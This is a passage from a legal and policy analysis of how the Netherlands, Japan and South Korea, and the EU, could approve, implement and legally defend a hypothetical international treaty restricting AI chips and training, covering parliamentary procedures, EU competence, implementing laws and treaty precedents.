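In Japan, according to Mori, the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's central legal office, usually reviews a treaty's text before the Cabinet decides to sign it. The Cabinet then makes a second decision, to ask the Diet for approval, and officials brief both the ruling and the opposition parties. The Bureau mainly checks that a treaty is consistent with the Constitution and existing law, so it would look closely at any clause that let foreign inspectors stop production at a private plant. Its opinions do not formally bind the Cabinet, but the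 opposition could easily criticize a government that ignored one.

In the Diet, the treaty normally goes first to the House of Representatives, the lower house. Its foreign affairs committee hears the foreign minister explain the treaty, questions the government and votes, and then the full house votes. The House of Councillors, the upper house, repeats these steps with its foreign affairs and defence committee. Article 56 of the Constitution requires a third of a house's members to be present for a vote and a majority of those present to pass a measure. Mori notes that the Diet often considers several treaties together, which saves time. A disputed AI treaty would probably need its own debate.

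If the two houses of Japan's Diet disagree on a treaty, the lower house's decision prevails. Article 61 of the constitution applies to treaties a rule that Article 60 sets for the budget (the text is in BIICL and CIL's *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of Japan*). If the upper house rejects a treaty that the lower house has approved, a joint committee of the two houses tries to reach agreement. If the committee fails, the lower house's decision becomes the decision of the Diet. The same happens if the upper house takes no final action within thirty days of receiving the treaty, not counting recesses.

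The most famous use of the thirty-day rule came in 1960, with the revised security treaty between Japan and the United States. The lower house approved the treaty just after midnight on 20 May, after police had removed Socialist members who were blocking the Speaker. The government had extended the Diet session that night so that the thirty days could run out before it ended. Despite huge protests, the treaty counted as approved on 19 June without a vote in the upper house. A cabinet that sends a treaty to the upper house too near the end of a session may be unable to use the rule.

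Ordinary bills have no such protection. Under Article 59, a bill that the upper house rejects becomes law only if the lower house passes it again by a two-thirds majority of the members present. If the upper house does nothing, the lower house must wait sixty days before it can treat the delay as a rejection. The difference makes sense because a failed bill leaves the old law in place, whereas a state without a budget cannot function properly and a treaty partner needs a single answer from Japan.

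For an AI treaty, this gap could matter more than the treaty vote. The lower house could approve the treaty alone, but the upper house could still block the bill giving inspectors access to factories. The government would then have permission to ratify a treaty with duties it could not carry out.

In practice, the Diet accepts or rejects a treaty as a whole. Japanese scholars have debated whether it may amend one, but any change would need the other parties' agreement. Committees can add a resolution urging the government to act, for example by consulting chip firms before accepting a quota. Such a resolution has political weight but no legal force. After the Diet approves a treaty, the Cabinet ratifies it and the Emperor attests the ratification document, a ceremonial act he has no discretion to refuse.

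### South Korea

Article 89 of South Korea's Constitution requires the State Council, the country's cabinet, to discuss a draft treaty before the president can conclude it. The council's members serve under the president, so it is unlikely to stop a treaty the president wants. The government then asks the National Assembly to consent.

The request goes to the Assembly's Foreign Affairs and Unification Committee. Under the National Assembly Act, the committee normally waits twenty days before taking up a new item, unless it votes to treat the item as urgent. A third of its members can then send a disputed item to a smaller mediation committee for up to ninety days. A committee majority that opposes the treaty can also leave it on the agenda without a vote. Since 2012, the Act has let three-fifths of the Assembly or of the committee put a stalled item on a timetable for a plenary vote, but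 a government with a narrow majority would need opposition support to do this.

In the plenary, the ordinary rule of Article 49 requires more than half of all members to be present and more than half of those present to vote in favour. A tie counts as rejection. The Assembly has 300 seats, so a treaty can pass with as few as 76 votes if 151 members are present. No second chamber can block the treaty or reverse its rejection. If the Assembly does nothing, the treaty has no consent, whereas under the Dutch tacit procedure and in Japan's upper house a treaty can go through when a deadline passes without action.

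By the time the Assembly votes, members can only accept or reject the text. They can attach an opinion, but the constitutional articles on treaties that the Centre for International Law reproduces contain no procedure for imposing binding conditions. Members have more leverage through the accompanying laws, which they can amend. In the dispute over the $350 billion investment memorandum, the Assembly wrote its reporting requirements into the special law. It could do the same with an AI treaty, for example by requiring the government to report before accepting a cap on memory production.

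Parliament's consent allows the president to ratify a treaty but does not require the president to do so. A new president who took office after the vote could decline to ratify it.

### Applying a treaty before it takes effect

Provisional application means carrying out all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. The best-known example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Governments applied it provisionally from 1947 to 1994, according to *De ontwerprichtlijnen van de ILC over de voorlopige toepassing van verdragen* (2019) by the CAVV, a committee that advises the Dutch government on international law. Provisional application of an AI treaty could close the gap between signature and the last ratification, when firms would have a reason to stockpile chips.

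Section 15 of the Kingdom Act lets the Dutch government do this without a prior vote in parliament if the Kingdom's interests require it, but the government must inform parliament without delay. The Netherlands (2016) told the United Nations that the need for speed must outweigh parliament's interest in approving the treaty beforehand. The government's 2026 reply to the Council of Europe is stricter and refers to exceptional and compelling circumstances, wording that is not in Section 15. The Council of State also expects a specific justification, and has criticised a delay of almost two months in telling parliament.

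The Act also bars the government from provisionally applying any part of a treaty that conflicts with the Constitution or, if the treaty needs parliamentary approval, with Dutch statutes. The government could probably begin chip reporting or stricter export licensing early if officials already had the powers. Factory inspections and production caps would most likely have to wait for new legislation.

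Provisions that bind companies directly must also appear in the official treaty series before they apply. Under Staatsblad's *Rijkswet van 22 april 2026* (2026), a treaty will count as published on the day after its issue instead of at the start of the second month afterwards. The change will take effect on a date that the government sets by royal decree.

CAVV points out that a state applying a treaty provisionally has to carry out the provisions as if the treaty were in force, and is responsible under international law if it breaches them. It can end provisional application by telling the other states that it does not intend to join, as the Netherlands did with social security agreements with Brazil and Mali. Under the MIRI draft, leaving this way could be much easier than the slow and burdensome exit that full members would face. Negotiators who wanted to prevent such an easy exit would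 have to write exit terms for the provisional period too.

The constitutions of Japan and South Korea have no equivalent of Section 15. Japan's comes closest by letting the Diet approve a treaty afterwards "depending on circumstances", but this affects only the timing of approval and gives no general power to apply a treaty early. Both governments could still use existing powers, such as export licensing, to act in line with a treaty while parliament considered it. They would not be bound to do so and could change course if the vote failed.

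### Bodies, majorities and times

The times in the table are estimates, counted from signature. They assume that parliament is sitting, the government has the votes and any implementing bills are ready. The Dutch estimate for express approval is close to the 200-day average for all treaties. Strong opposition could make any route take much longer.

| Route | Bodies that can stop or delay the treaty | Majority needed | What parliament can change | Shortest realistic time |
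|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, tacit approval | Cabinet; either chamber, or a fifth of its members, can force a vote | None if nobody objects within 30 days | Nothing, unless members force a vote | About 3 months |
| Netherlands, express approval | Cabinet; House of Representatives; Senate | Simple majority in each chamber | The lower house can change reservations; the Senate can only accept or reject | About 6 months |
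| Netherlands, conflict with the Constitution | Cabinet; just over a third of those voting in either chamber | Two-thirds of votes cast in each chamber | Same as for express approval | 6 to 9 months |
| Japan | Cabinet; House of Representatives. The House of Councillors can delay the treaty by about 30 days, and can block ordinary bills unless two-thirds of the lower house override it | Simple majority in the lower house | Nothing in the text; non-binding resolutions only | 2 to 3 months |
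| South Korea | President; Foreign Affairs and Unification Committee; National Assembly | Simple majority, with more than half of all members present | Nothing in the text; non-binding opinions only | About 2 months |

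## Whether the European Union or the Netherlands would ratify

The Dutch parliament, the States General, votes on a treaty only if the Netherlands itself is going to join it. The European Union (EU) might join an AI treaty on chip exports instead of the Netherlands, because its 27 member states have handed it most of their trade policy and it can be a party to treaties in its own right.

Whether the EU, the Netherlands or both would ratify depends on competence, the EU's word for the legal power to act in a field. Where the EU has exclusive competence, member states may make laws and treaties only with the EU's permission or to carry out EU law, under Article 2 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Where competence is shared, member states may act as long as the EU has not. The EU also gains exclusive competence over a treaty that could affect its existing common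 rules, under Article 3(2) TFEU. A mixed agreement is a treaty that both the EU and its member states join, usually because some of its content lies outside the EU's exclusive competence.

### Who may conclude a treaty on chip exports

The case for ratification by the EU starts with the common commercial policy, which is the EU's trade policy towards the rest of the world. This policy is an exclusive EU competence and, under Article 207 TFEU, includes export policy. However, chipmaking machines are dual-use items, with both civilian and military uses, so a government might argue that controlling them is a matter of security and not of trade.

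The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected that argument in two German cases in 1995. In *Werner*, German officials had refused a company a licence to export an industrial furnace to Libya. In *Leifer*, prosecutors had charged exporters with sending chemical products and plant parts to Iraq without licences. The Court held that controls on dual-use exports belong to commercial policy even when their purpose is security. Otherwise, it reasoned, each state could set the limits of the EU's power according to its own view of its security. Germany could keep its licensing rules only because an EU regulation permitted national restrictions on grounds of public security.

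Regulation 2021/821, the current EU law on dual-use exports, rests on Article 207 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It sets a common list of controlled items, while national officials decide on each licence. Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control items not on the common list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used Article 9 in 2023 to require licences for some of ASML's machines.

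Dutch officials could argue for national ratification on the grounds that they chose which machines to list and they issue the licences. Article 15 of the Regulation requires them to consider commitments that member states have accepted by ratifying treaties, which implies that states ratify some treaties affecting exports. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union also leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state.

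For a binding treaty, that case is fairly weak. Article 9 permits national rules, but the EU could narrow that permission by amending the Regulation. Permission to adopt a national rule also does not obviously include permission to promise other countries that the rule will stay. Each time the EU adds chipmaking equipment to the common list, as it did in 2025, it leaves less for national lists to cover. The Court has also held repeatedly that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The decision to ratify a treaty that only denied exports would therefore most likely belong to the EU alone.

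### How one clause can make a treaty mixed

Most of the proposed AI agreements cover more than exports, and the Court's Opinion 2/15 of 2017 shows that even a few commitments outside trade can require the member states to take part. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had negotiated a trade agreement with Singapore and asked the Court whether the EU could conclude it alone. The Court examined whether each commitment was meant to promote, facilitate or govern trade and had direct and immediate effects on it. Nearly all of them met this test, even those in the chapter on labour and environmental standards.

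The exceptions were portfolio investment, such as buying shares without seeking control of a company, and a procedure that let investors take a government to arbitration. Arbitration removed disputes from national courts, so the Court required the member states' consent. Because of these few provisions, the EU could not conclude the agreement alone. Negotiators then split it into a trade part, which took effect in 2019 without a vote in any national parliament, and an investment part, which needed approval from all of them.

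The table sorts the clauses of a hypothetical AI treaty in the same way. No court has ruled on any of them, so the sorting is an inference from the EU's founding treaties and existing law.

| Clause | Likely competence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to export chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders | EU, exclusive | Export policy is part of the common commercial policy |
| Limits on training commercial AI systems | EU, probably exclusive | The EU's AI Act already regulates the largest models, although it exempts research and development before a model reaches the market |
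| Production caps and monitoring of chip factories | Shared | No common EU rule limits how many chips a factory may make |
| Bans on research into chip fabrication | Shared | Under Article 4(3) TFEU, EU research policy does not stop member states from having their own |
| Inspection of military or intelligence data centres | National | National security remains with each member state |
| Contributions to the inspectorate's budget | Depends on who pays | In a 1979 opinion on a natural rubber agreement, the Court held that member states had to take part if they financed it |

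When ASML ships a machine to a factory in Ireland or Germany, EU law treats the sale as trade within the single market, not as an export. The MIRI draft would require Executive Council consent for such sales. That would interfere with the free movement of goods between EU countries, so the Dutch government could hardly agree to it alone.

An agreement that falls under shared competence does not have to be mixed. In 2017, in a dispute between Germany and the Council over international railway rules, the Court accepted that the EU may exercise a shared competence alone if enough governments agree. Governments often refuse because they want their own seats and votes. National security is much harder to hand over, so a treaty that sent inspectors into defence ministries' data centres would almost have to be mixed.

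A treaty limited to refusing exports would require the least of the Netherlands, and the Dutch parliament, the States General, would be least likely to vote on it. Provisions for factory inspectors and research bans would give parliament a much stronger claim to a vote.

### Three routes and their veto points

If the EU alone joined the treaty, the Commission would first ask the Council of the European Union, where a minister from each member state votes, for permission to negotiate. Once there was a text, the Commission would propose that the Council sign the treaty and later conclude it, the EU's term for deciding to be bound. On trade, the Council normally decides by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The European Parliament must also consent, but it cannot change the text.

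The Netherlands could not block a qualified majority alone, since it has about 4 percent of the EU's population and blocking takes at least four states. The House of Representatives could press the Dutch minister to vote against the treaty, but the minister could still be outvoted. If the Council decided that the treaty was mainly about international security, it would generally need unanimity, which would give all 27 member states a veto, including the Netherlands.

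For a **mixed agreement**, the EU takes all the same decisions and the Netherlands also approves the treaty through its own parliament. When the EU has a single partner, as with CETA, its trade agreement with Canada, every member state has to ratify before the whole text can take effect. A worldwide treaty can enter into force before they all ratify. The EU ratified the Paris climate agreement in October 2016 alongside only seven of its members, and the agreement entered into force a month later. The Netherlands did not ratify until July 2017. The Court confirmed in 2021 that the Council may wait for all the member states before concluding a mixed agreement but does not have to.

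If a treaty admits only states but falls partly within the EU's exclusive competence, the EU cannot join it and member states need the EU's authorisation to ratify it. This was the case with the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. In March 2014 the Council, with the European Parliament's consent, authorised member states to ratify it "in the interests of the European Union", and the Netherlands did so that December.

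On this route the Dutch parliament keeps its vote, but the government cannot ratify until the EU has acted, so the delays can add up. An AI treaty could well take this route, because Belfield's plan and the MIRI draft are modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which admit only states.

### The Council of Europe AI convention

The EU and its member states have already disagreed over who should join an AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, began negotiating its AI convention in 2022. The European Commission argued that the whole subject fell within the EU's exclusive competence because the convention would overlap with the AI Act, then still a proposal.

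The Dutch cabinet wanted a mixed agreement. Foreign Minister Hoekstra (2022), in *Aanbeveling onderhandelingsmandaat voor de Europese Commissie over het AI-verdrag*, accepted that the EU should negotiate the parts that overlapped with its own rules, probably most of the text. The cabinet thought that national security, law enforcement and human rights might fall outside the EU's exclusive competence. It feared a precedent that would keep shifting negotiating power to the EU, and it wanted to remain free to seek its own allies in the talks.

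The Dutch prevailed at first, when the Council gave the Commission a mandate in November 2022 only for matters of exclusive competence. According to interviews by Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Commission officials had deliberately slowed the talks until they had a mandate, and serious negotiation did not begin until spring 2023. A treaty that the United States and China drafted quickly could face the same delay before the EU began negotiating.

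Dutch members of parliament from the liberal party VVD asked which parts of the convention remained national matters. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), the state secretary for the interior replied that member states kept the final decision on national security. But in practice they had agreed to coordinate on every subject and keep to the EU's position.

The case for a mixed agreement failed at the signing stage. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024) records 24 governments in favour of signature by the EU and three abstentions. Portugal formally stated its view that competence was shared, especially over matters the AI Act did not cover. The EU signed on 5 September 2024, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) on concluding the convention followed nine months later.

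Italy still saw grounds for both the EU and its member states to join, according to its statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Einde van de schriftelijke procedure* (2025), but it voted with all the others to request the European Parliament's consent. Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The governments accepted in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), adopted on 21 April, that the convention overlapped so much with the AI Act that "only the Union should become a party". The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing.

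The Dutch parliament had no vote on approving the convention because the Netherlands never signed it, so the government had no treaty to submit under Article 91 of the Constitution. Parliament also heard little about the EU's ratification. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Verslag Raad van Europa Ministeriele Vergadering 14-15 mei 2026* (2026), the foreign minister's report to the lower house on the meeting where the EU ratified, covers Ukraine, migration and foreign disinformation but not the AI convention.

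The convention is not yet in force. It takes effect about three months after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed only the EU's ratification. Japan had signed on 11 February 2025 but not ratified, and South Korea had not signed.

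Leaving ratification to the EU has made the threshold harder to reach. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council members. The EU's 27 member states are staying out for now, so all three must come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. The Dutch cabinet, meanwhile, told parliament in its *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025) that it has been encouraging as many countries as possible to join.

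The Dutch parliament may still get a vote. A conference of the parties to the convention can recommend how to interpret it and consider amendments, and the EU wants 27 votes there, one for each member state. If it cannot get them, the Council of the European Union expects the Commission to propose that member states join alongside the EU. France insisted on this before signature. To join, the Netherlands would need its parliament's approval, much as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty.

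The convention helps the Commission as a precedent for a chip treaty mainly on limits to AI training, where the AI Act already applies. It is a poor guide to production caps or inspections, which the AI Act does not regulate. The convention also excludes activities that protect national security, and a chip treaty could hardly do the same. In their April decision, the governments declined to settle the matter in advance and called for a fresh assessment of competence for each future AI agreement.

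### Naming the Netherlands as a required state

If an AI treaty required every state on a list to ratify before it entered into force, as the nuclear test-ban treaty does with 44 states, the Netherlands would probably be listed because of ASML. If the treaty also fell within the EU's exclusive competence, EU law would not allow the Netherlands to ratify alone. The Council could authorise ratification, but a blocking minority of other member states, or a majority in the European Parliament, could refuse. That refusal would keep the treaty from entering into force, even if the Netherlands were the only European state on the list.

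The Dutch government could also ratify without permission. Other parties could probably still hold it to the treaty, since international law rarely lets a state escape a treaty by arguing that it broke its own rules when it joined. But the Commission could take the Netherlands to the Court of Justice, and the government would be unlikely to risk that for an AI treaty because the country depends on the single market.

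If the treaty named only the EU, it would cover exports but leave a gap wherever it needed national powers, for instance to admit inspectors to a factory. A safer clause would require ratification by the EU, the Netherlands or both, according to their competences, and require the EU to declare which duties it was taking on. The drafters would also need a rule for counting ratifications. Under the Paris Agreement, the EU's ratification does not count in addition to those of its members.

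The same uncertainty would affect any Dutch seat on the MIRI draft's Executive Council. If the EU were the party responsible for export controls, the Commission could claim the seat, and the other 26 member states would expect a say in how it voted on ASML's machines.

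## Changing export-control and industry law before ratification

Under international law, a state that ratifies a treaty cannot excuse a failure to carry it out by pointing to gaps in its own statutes. If an AI treaty required Japan to admit foreign inspectors to a chip factory, but no Japanese law obliged the owner to let them in, Japan would be in breach the first time the owner refused. States therefore usually pass any implementing legislation before they ratify. The Netherlands would have to do much of this legislating even if only the EU joined the treaty, since Dutch officials would still have to enter Dutch factories.

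### Japan's rule of having the law ready

Japanese officials follow a principle called *kanzen tanpo shugi*, roughly "the principle of full guarantee", under which Japan does not ratify a treaty until it has all the domestic law it needs to perform every duty in it. The principle is a custom (Seta 2010, *Japan Country Report*) and does not appear in the Constitution. Before negotiators settle a treaty's final text, the ministries concerned usually agree on whether Japan will need new statutes. The responsible ministry then drafts the bill, and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau examines it along with the Japanese translation of the treaty. Japanese negotiators would therefore know early which clauses of an AI treaty needed a difficult bill, and would have a reason to resist them while the text could still change.

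Japan may still need a new law to carry out a treaty, even though treaties have legal force there without further steps and rank above ordinary statutes. Japanese courts apply a treaty directly only if its wording is precise. In a 1993 case that Seta quotes, the Tokyo High Court asked for particular clarity where a treaty obliges the state to act or spend money. Courts have never applied a treaty directly as criminal law, because Article 31 of the Constitution allows punishment only under a procedure established by law. Cabinet orders may not contain penalties unless a statute authorises them, a constitutional rule that Japan cited in its August 2026 reply to the Council of Europe.

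This caution can delay ratification. Japan took part in adopting the statute of the International Criminal Court in 1998 but did not join until 2007. *How do states join the International Criminal Court?* attributes part of the delay to the difficulty of fitting domestic law to the treaty. The Netherlands ratified the same statute in July 2001 and passed its law on cooperating with the court eleven months later, just before the statute entered into force. Ratifying first is quicker, but if parliament had then rejected the law, the Netherlands would have been bound by duties it could not perform.

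### Export limits under existing law

Ministers in all three states already control many exports, but they have far less power over what happens inside factories and laboratories.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to export goods that could endanger international peace and security. The Cabinet lists the goods in broad terms, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets the technical details by ordinance. On 31 March 2023 METI proposed adding 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. It issued the ordinance on 23 May, and the rules took effect on 23 July. Exporters got a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, excluding China. The change took less than four months and needed no vote in the Diet.

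The same Act lets the Cabinet require approval for exports so that Japan can carry out treaties it has concluded. Japan could probably use that power to meet a treaty duty to refuse chips and equipment to outsiders. Japan also told the Council of Europe that it can provisionally apply a treaty that needs Diet approval if the treaty allows this and existing laws and budgets cover its duties. Export limits could then begin before the treaty entered into force.

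The Dutch trade minister has tightened export controls through ministerial regulations, which the House of Representatives could question but did not have to approve. From 1 September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light and are a generation older than EUV. The regulation also covered some deposition equipment. On 6 September 2024 the government announced that two older ASML models would also need a licence from the next day. It added certain measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April 2025. The government can also revoke licences. On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked one for shipments to China.

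South Korea's Foreign Trade Act lets the trade minister set the list of controlled goods by public notice. In April 2023 the ministry used such a notice to expand a special list of goods that needed a licence for export to Russia and Belarus, from 57 items to 798. The main Korean list traditionally follows international regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. An amendment that took effect in August 2024 also allows the minister to follow comparable multilateral cooperation outside those regimes, which would suit an agreement among a few chipmaking states.

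The Wassenaar Arrangement has no legal force, but governments tend to follow it because departing from such an understanding carries political risk, as the Japanese diplomat Ishigaki (2021) notes in *外交実務と国際法*. So officials in Tokyo, The Hague and Seoul are used to turning a shared list into national licensing rules. An AI agreement could add items to these lists without creating a new system.

Existing powers would be less useful for enforcing the MIRI draft's rule on sales between members. It is easier to justify on grounds of national or international security keeping a lithography machine from a country outside the treaty than stopping ASML from supplying a Samsung plant in South Korea because the United States or China had objected. The Dutch government might want explicit legislation before refusing such a sale.

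### Duties that would need a statute

The MIRI draft would regulate many people who have never applied for an export licence. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that this much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could apply to universities and medium-sized companies. Owners would have to report their chips, and domestic law-enforcement agencies would help find unreported ones. Export laws let officials question exporters and inspect their records, but they were not designed for a national register of chip owners.

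The draft also requires approval for training runs above 10²² operations, a hundredth of the level it bans. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would interview researchers and gather information from whistleblowers to check compliance with the limits on research. These rules would restrict property, business and scientific work. Article 37 of South Korea's Constitution permits such restrictions only by Act of the National Assembly, and Dutch and Japanese officials would also need a statutory basis to impose penalties.

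South Korea's law on protecting industrial technology also restricts the transfer abroad of designated "national core technologies", which include methods for making memory chips. A foreign inspector who took detailed production data out of an SK hynix plant could fall under these rules, so the Assembly would probably have to exempt inspectors.

Criminal penalties raise a drafting problem, since people must be able to tell from the law what it forbids. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex and let the inspectorate elaborate and modify the list of dangerous AI activities over time. A national statute could authorise the cabinet to copy each change into domestic rules, but legislators would then be attaching prison sentences to a list that a foreign body could extend, and opponents of the treaty would surely object to that.

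### Foreign inspectors in chemical plants

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each passed a law letting international inspectors into private industry before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention, which opened for signature in 1993, requires its members to make its prohibitions part of their criminal law. Chemical companies have to declare certain activities and accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The table gives the dates, along with three later cases in which Japan or South Korea changed its law before ratifying.

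| Treaty | State | Domestic law enacted | Treaty ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Japan | April 1995 | September 1995 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Netherlands | June 1995 | June 1995 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | South Korea | August 1996 | April 1997 |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | Japan | June 1997 | July 1997 |
| Labour conventions on the right to organise | South Korea | December 2020 (Assembly vote) | April 2021 |
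| Labour convention on abolishing forced labour | Japan | June 2021 | July 2022 |

A terrorist attack partly explains Japan's timing. On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people, and the Diet finished the chemical weapons bill within weeks. South Korea ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 28 April 1997, eight months after enacting its law and one day before the convention entered into force.

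The chemical laws are a good model for factory access. They give inspectors a right to enter, provide for national officials to accompany them and punish firms that obstruct them. They are a weaker precedent for the rest of an AI treaty, because most chemical companies make products the convention does not restrict and can sell as much as they like after an inspection. A cap on AI chips would reduce sales of the product that SK hynix and Samsung most want to make.

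Japan's law for the nuclear test-ban treaty gives inspectors similar access. The Diet amended the statute on nuclear materials and reactors because the executive could not carry out the treaty by itself (Fukui 2024, *日本における国際文書の国内実施*). Inspectors may enter land and buildings with Japanese officials, take photographs, measure radioactivity and collect small samples. Anyone who causes a nuclear explosion faces up to seven years in prison. The offence also covers attempts, as well as acts by Japanese nationals abroad.

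These provisions have never applied, because the amending law takes effect only when the treaty does. Legislators could include the same condition in a law implementing an AI treaty, to reassure chip firms that they would carry no burden until their foreign competitors did. But a definition of an AI chip could be out of date within a few years, whereas the meaning of a nuclear explosion has not changed since 1997. If other countries were slow to ratify, the Diet might have to amend the law before it took effect.

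### South Korea's labour conventions

South Korea's Assembly changed its labour laws in December 2020 so that the country could join conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. The changes let dismissed and unemployed workers join company unions, removed a rule that barred higher-ranking civil servants from unions, and dropped a ban on paying full-time union officials. Two months later a subcommittee of the foreign affairs committee took up three conventions, as Moon reported in *Approval of ILO Core Convention Bill... EU Pressure Risk Decreases*. Members of the opposition People Power Party walked out before the votes on the two that protected union rights, and the ruling Democratic Party approved those two without them. The full Assembly consented on 26 February 2021.

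The EU had pressed for this, beginning a dispute procedure in 2018 under its trade agreement with South Korea and complaining that Seoul had neglected its promise to work towards joining the conventions. Outside pressure and a government majority got both the laws and the treaties through in less than three months. South Korea could ratify without first satisfying every critic of its domestic law. Neither side regarded the matter as closed, and Moon reported that unions wanted another amendment because the new law still restricted who could hold union office and left out many workers without regular employment contracts.

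South Korea's government had left another ILO convention, on abolishing forced labour, out of the package. Its law allowed prison with compulsory labour for some political offences, which was hard to reconcile with the convention. Japan had a similar difficulty with penalties for political activity and strikes by public employees. It amended those laws in 2021 and ratified in 2022, 65 years after the ILO adopted the convention. Japan's ambassador in Geneva said when depositing the ratification that the country had needed to change its laws first, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan ratifies ILO convention against forced labour after amending relevant domestic laws*.

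### When the bill is harder to pass than the treaty

Japan's accession to the United Nations convention against organised crime shows how long an implementing bill can hold up a treaty. The Diet approved the convention in May 2003. The government maintained that Japan could not join until it had made planning serious crimes an offence, even if nobody carried them out. Three bills to do this lapsed when the lower house was dissolved in 2003, 2005 and 2009. Opponents feared that police would use the offence to justify surveillance. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations also argued that the bill was unnecessary because existing criminal law already met most of the convention's requirements.

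The government submitted a new version in March 2017, and it became law on 15 June after the ruling coalition skipped the committee vote in the upper house. Japan joined the convention in July, fourteen years after the Diet approved it. A bill on chip factories would alarm fewer people than a conspiracy law, but it would face a few wealthy opponents who know the subject in detail and could ask for specific changes to the text.

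Japan's upper house can block a bill more easily than a treaty. The navy stopped refuelling foreign warships in the Indian Ocean in November 2007, when the law allowing it expired. The opposition controlled the upper house, and the government passed a new law in January 2008 only because it held two-thirds of the lower house. A cabinet with a smaller majority would have needed opposition votes. On 25 April, the upper house rejected an agreement on paying for American bases in Japan, but the agreement took effect as the Diet's decision the same day.

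South Korea's Assembly decides on the treaty and the bill by the same majority, but the bill needs an extra review. After the committee responsible for its subject has considered it, the bill goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks its legal form and has often delayed contested bills. A request for consent to a treaty does not need this second review. An AI treaty could also require several bills, with one committee handling chip plants and another handling AI research.

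In the Netherlands, too, the treaty and the implementing bill usually need the same majority, but amendments could make the implementing bill harder to pass. The Dutch House of Representatives could, for example, narrow an inspector's right of entry or remove a penalty. The Diet and the Korean Assembly can amend their own bills in the same way. If a legislature weakened its bill too much, the government would have to either ratify without adequate law or wait for another bill.

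### Enabling laws and joint votes

Parliaments could avoid some of these votes by giving ministers broad powers in advance. The Dutch Sanctions Act of 1977 allowed ministers to restrict trade and financial dealings to carry out international decisions on peace and security. Japan's chemical weapons law lets the Cabinet specify the controlled chemicals by order, so the Diet does not have to vote whenever the list changes. A similar AI law could set the inspectors' powers and the maximum penalties, and leave chip specifications and computing thresholds to the government.

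A broad enabling law would help most with later changes. It would still have to pass, including in Japan's upper house, and the breadth that made it useful would give legislators a reason to object. They might let a minister add a new processor to a register but not set production quotas or ban a line of research. They would probably write limits or reporting duties into the law.

The Diet could also consider the treaty and the bill together. Seta acknowledges that different committees could in theory reach different views on the two, but finds that this causes no problem in practice because the ministries and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau have already made the texts consistent. In 2016, the Diet instead had a special committee in each house consider both the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, and a single bill amending eleven laws. This saved time and let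 the parties bargain over the whole package. However, the Diet voted on the agreement and the bill separately, so under the same procedure an upper house majority that disliked the AI treaty could still reject the bill.

Negotiators could reduce the burden by dividing the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that separate agreements would cover different parts of their draft, as happened with nuclear weapons. Export limits could come first under existing law, followed by inspections and production caps once each state had its statutes ready. This would disadvantage the states that legislated promptly, because their chip firms would be under supervision while competitors' home parliaments were still debating their bills.

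## Whether courts can block or undo treaty approval

Opponents who lose a vote on a treaty can still go to court. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court voided the act approving a European patent court because fewer than two-thirds of the members of parliament had voted for it. The agreement could not enter into force without Germany, so the other countries had to wait for the German parliament to vote again. The patent court opened in 2023. No court in the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea has blocked a treaty in this way.

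An opponent could ask a judge to review what the treaty says, how the state approved it, or the decisions officials later make under it. Judges in all three states are much more willing to review these decisions than the treaty itself.

### The Netherlands

Article 120 of the Dutch Constitution forbids courts to review the constitutionality of Acts of Parliament and treaties. Besselink and Claes trace the ban on reviewing statutes to 1848. According to the Dutch government's *Wijziging van de Grondwet ter invoering van de rechterlijke bevoegdheid*, the explanatory memorandum to a proposed amendment, the ban on reviewing treaties mainly concerns procedure. A Dutch judge may not even ask whether parliament should have used the two-thirds majority, so a Dutch court could not remedy the mistake that undid the German act. The government reasons that it and parliament should settle constitutional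 doubts before they bind the Kingdom, because afterwards they cannot repair the treaty without the other parties.

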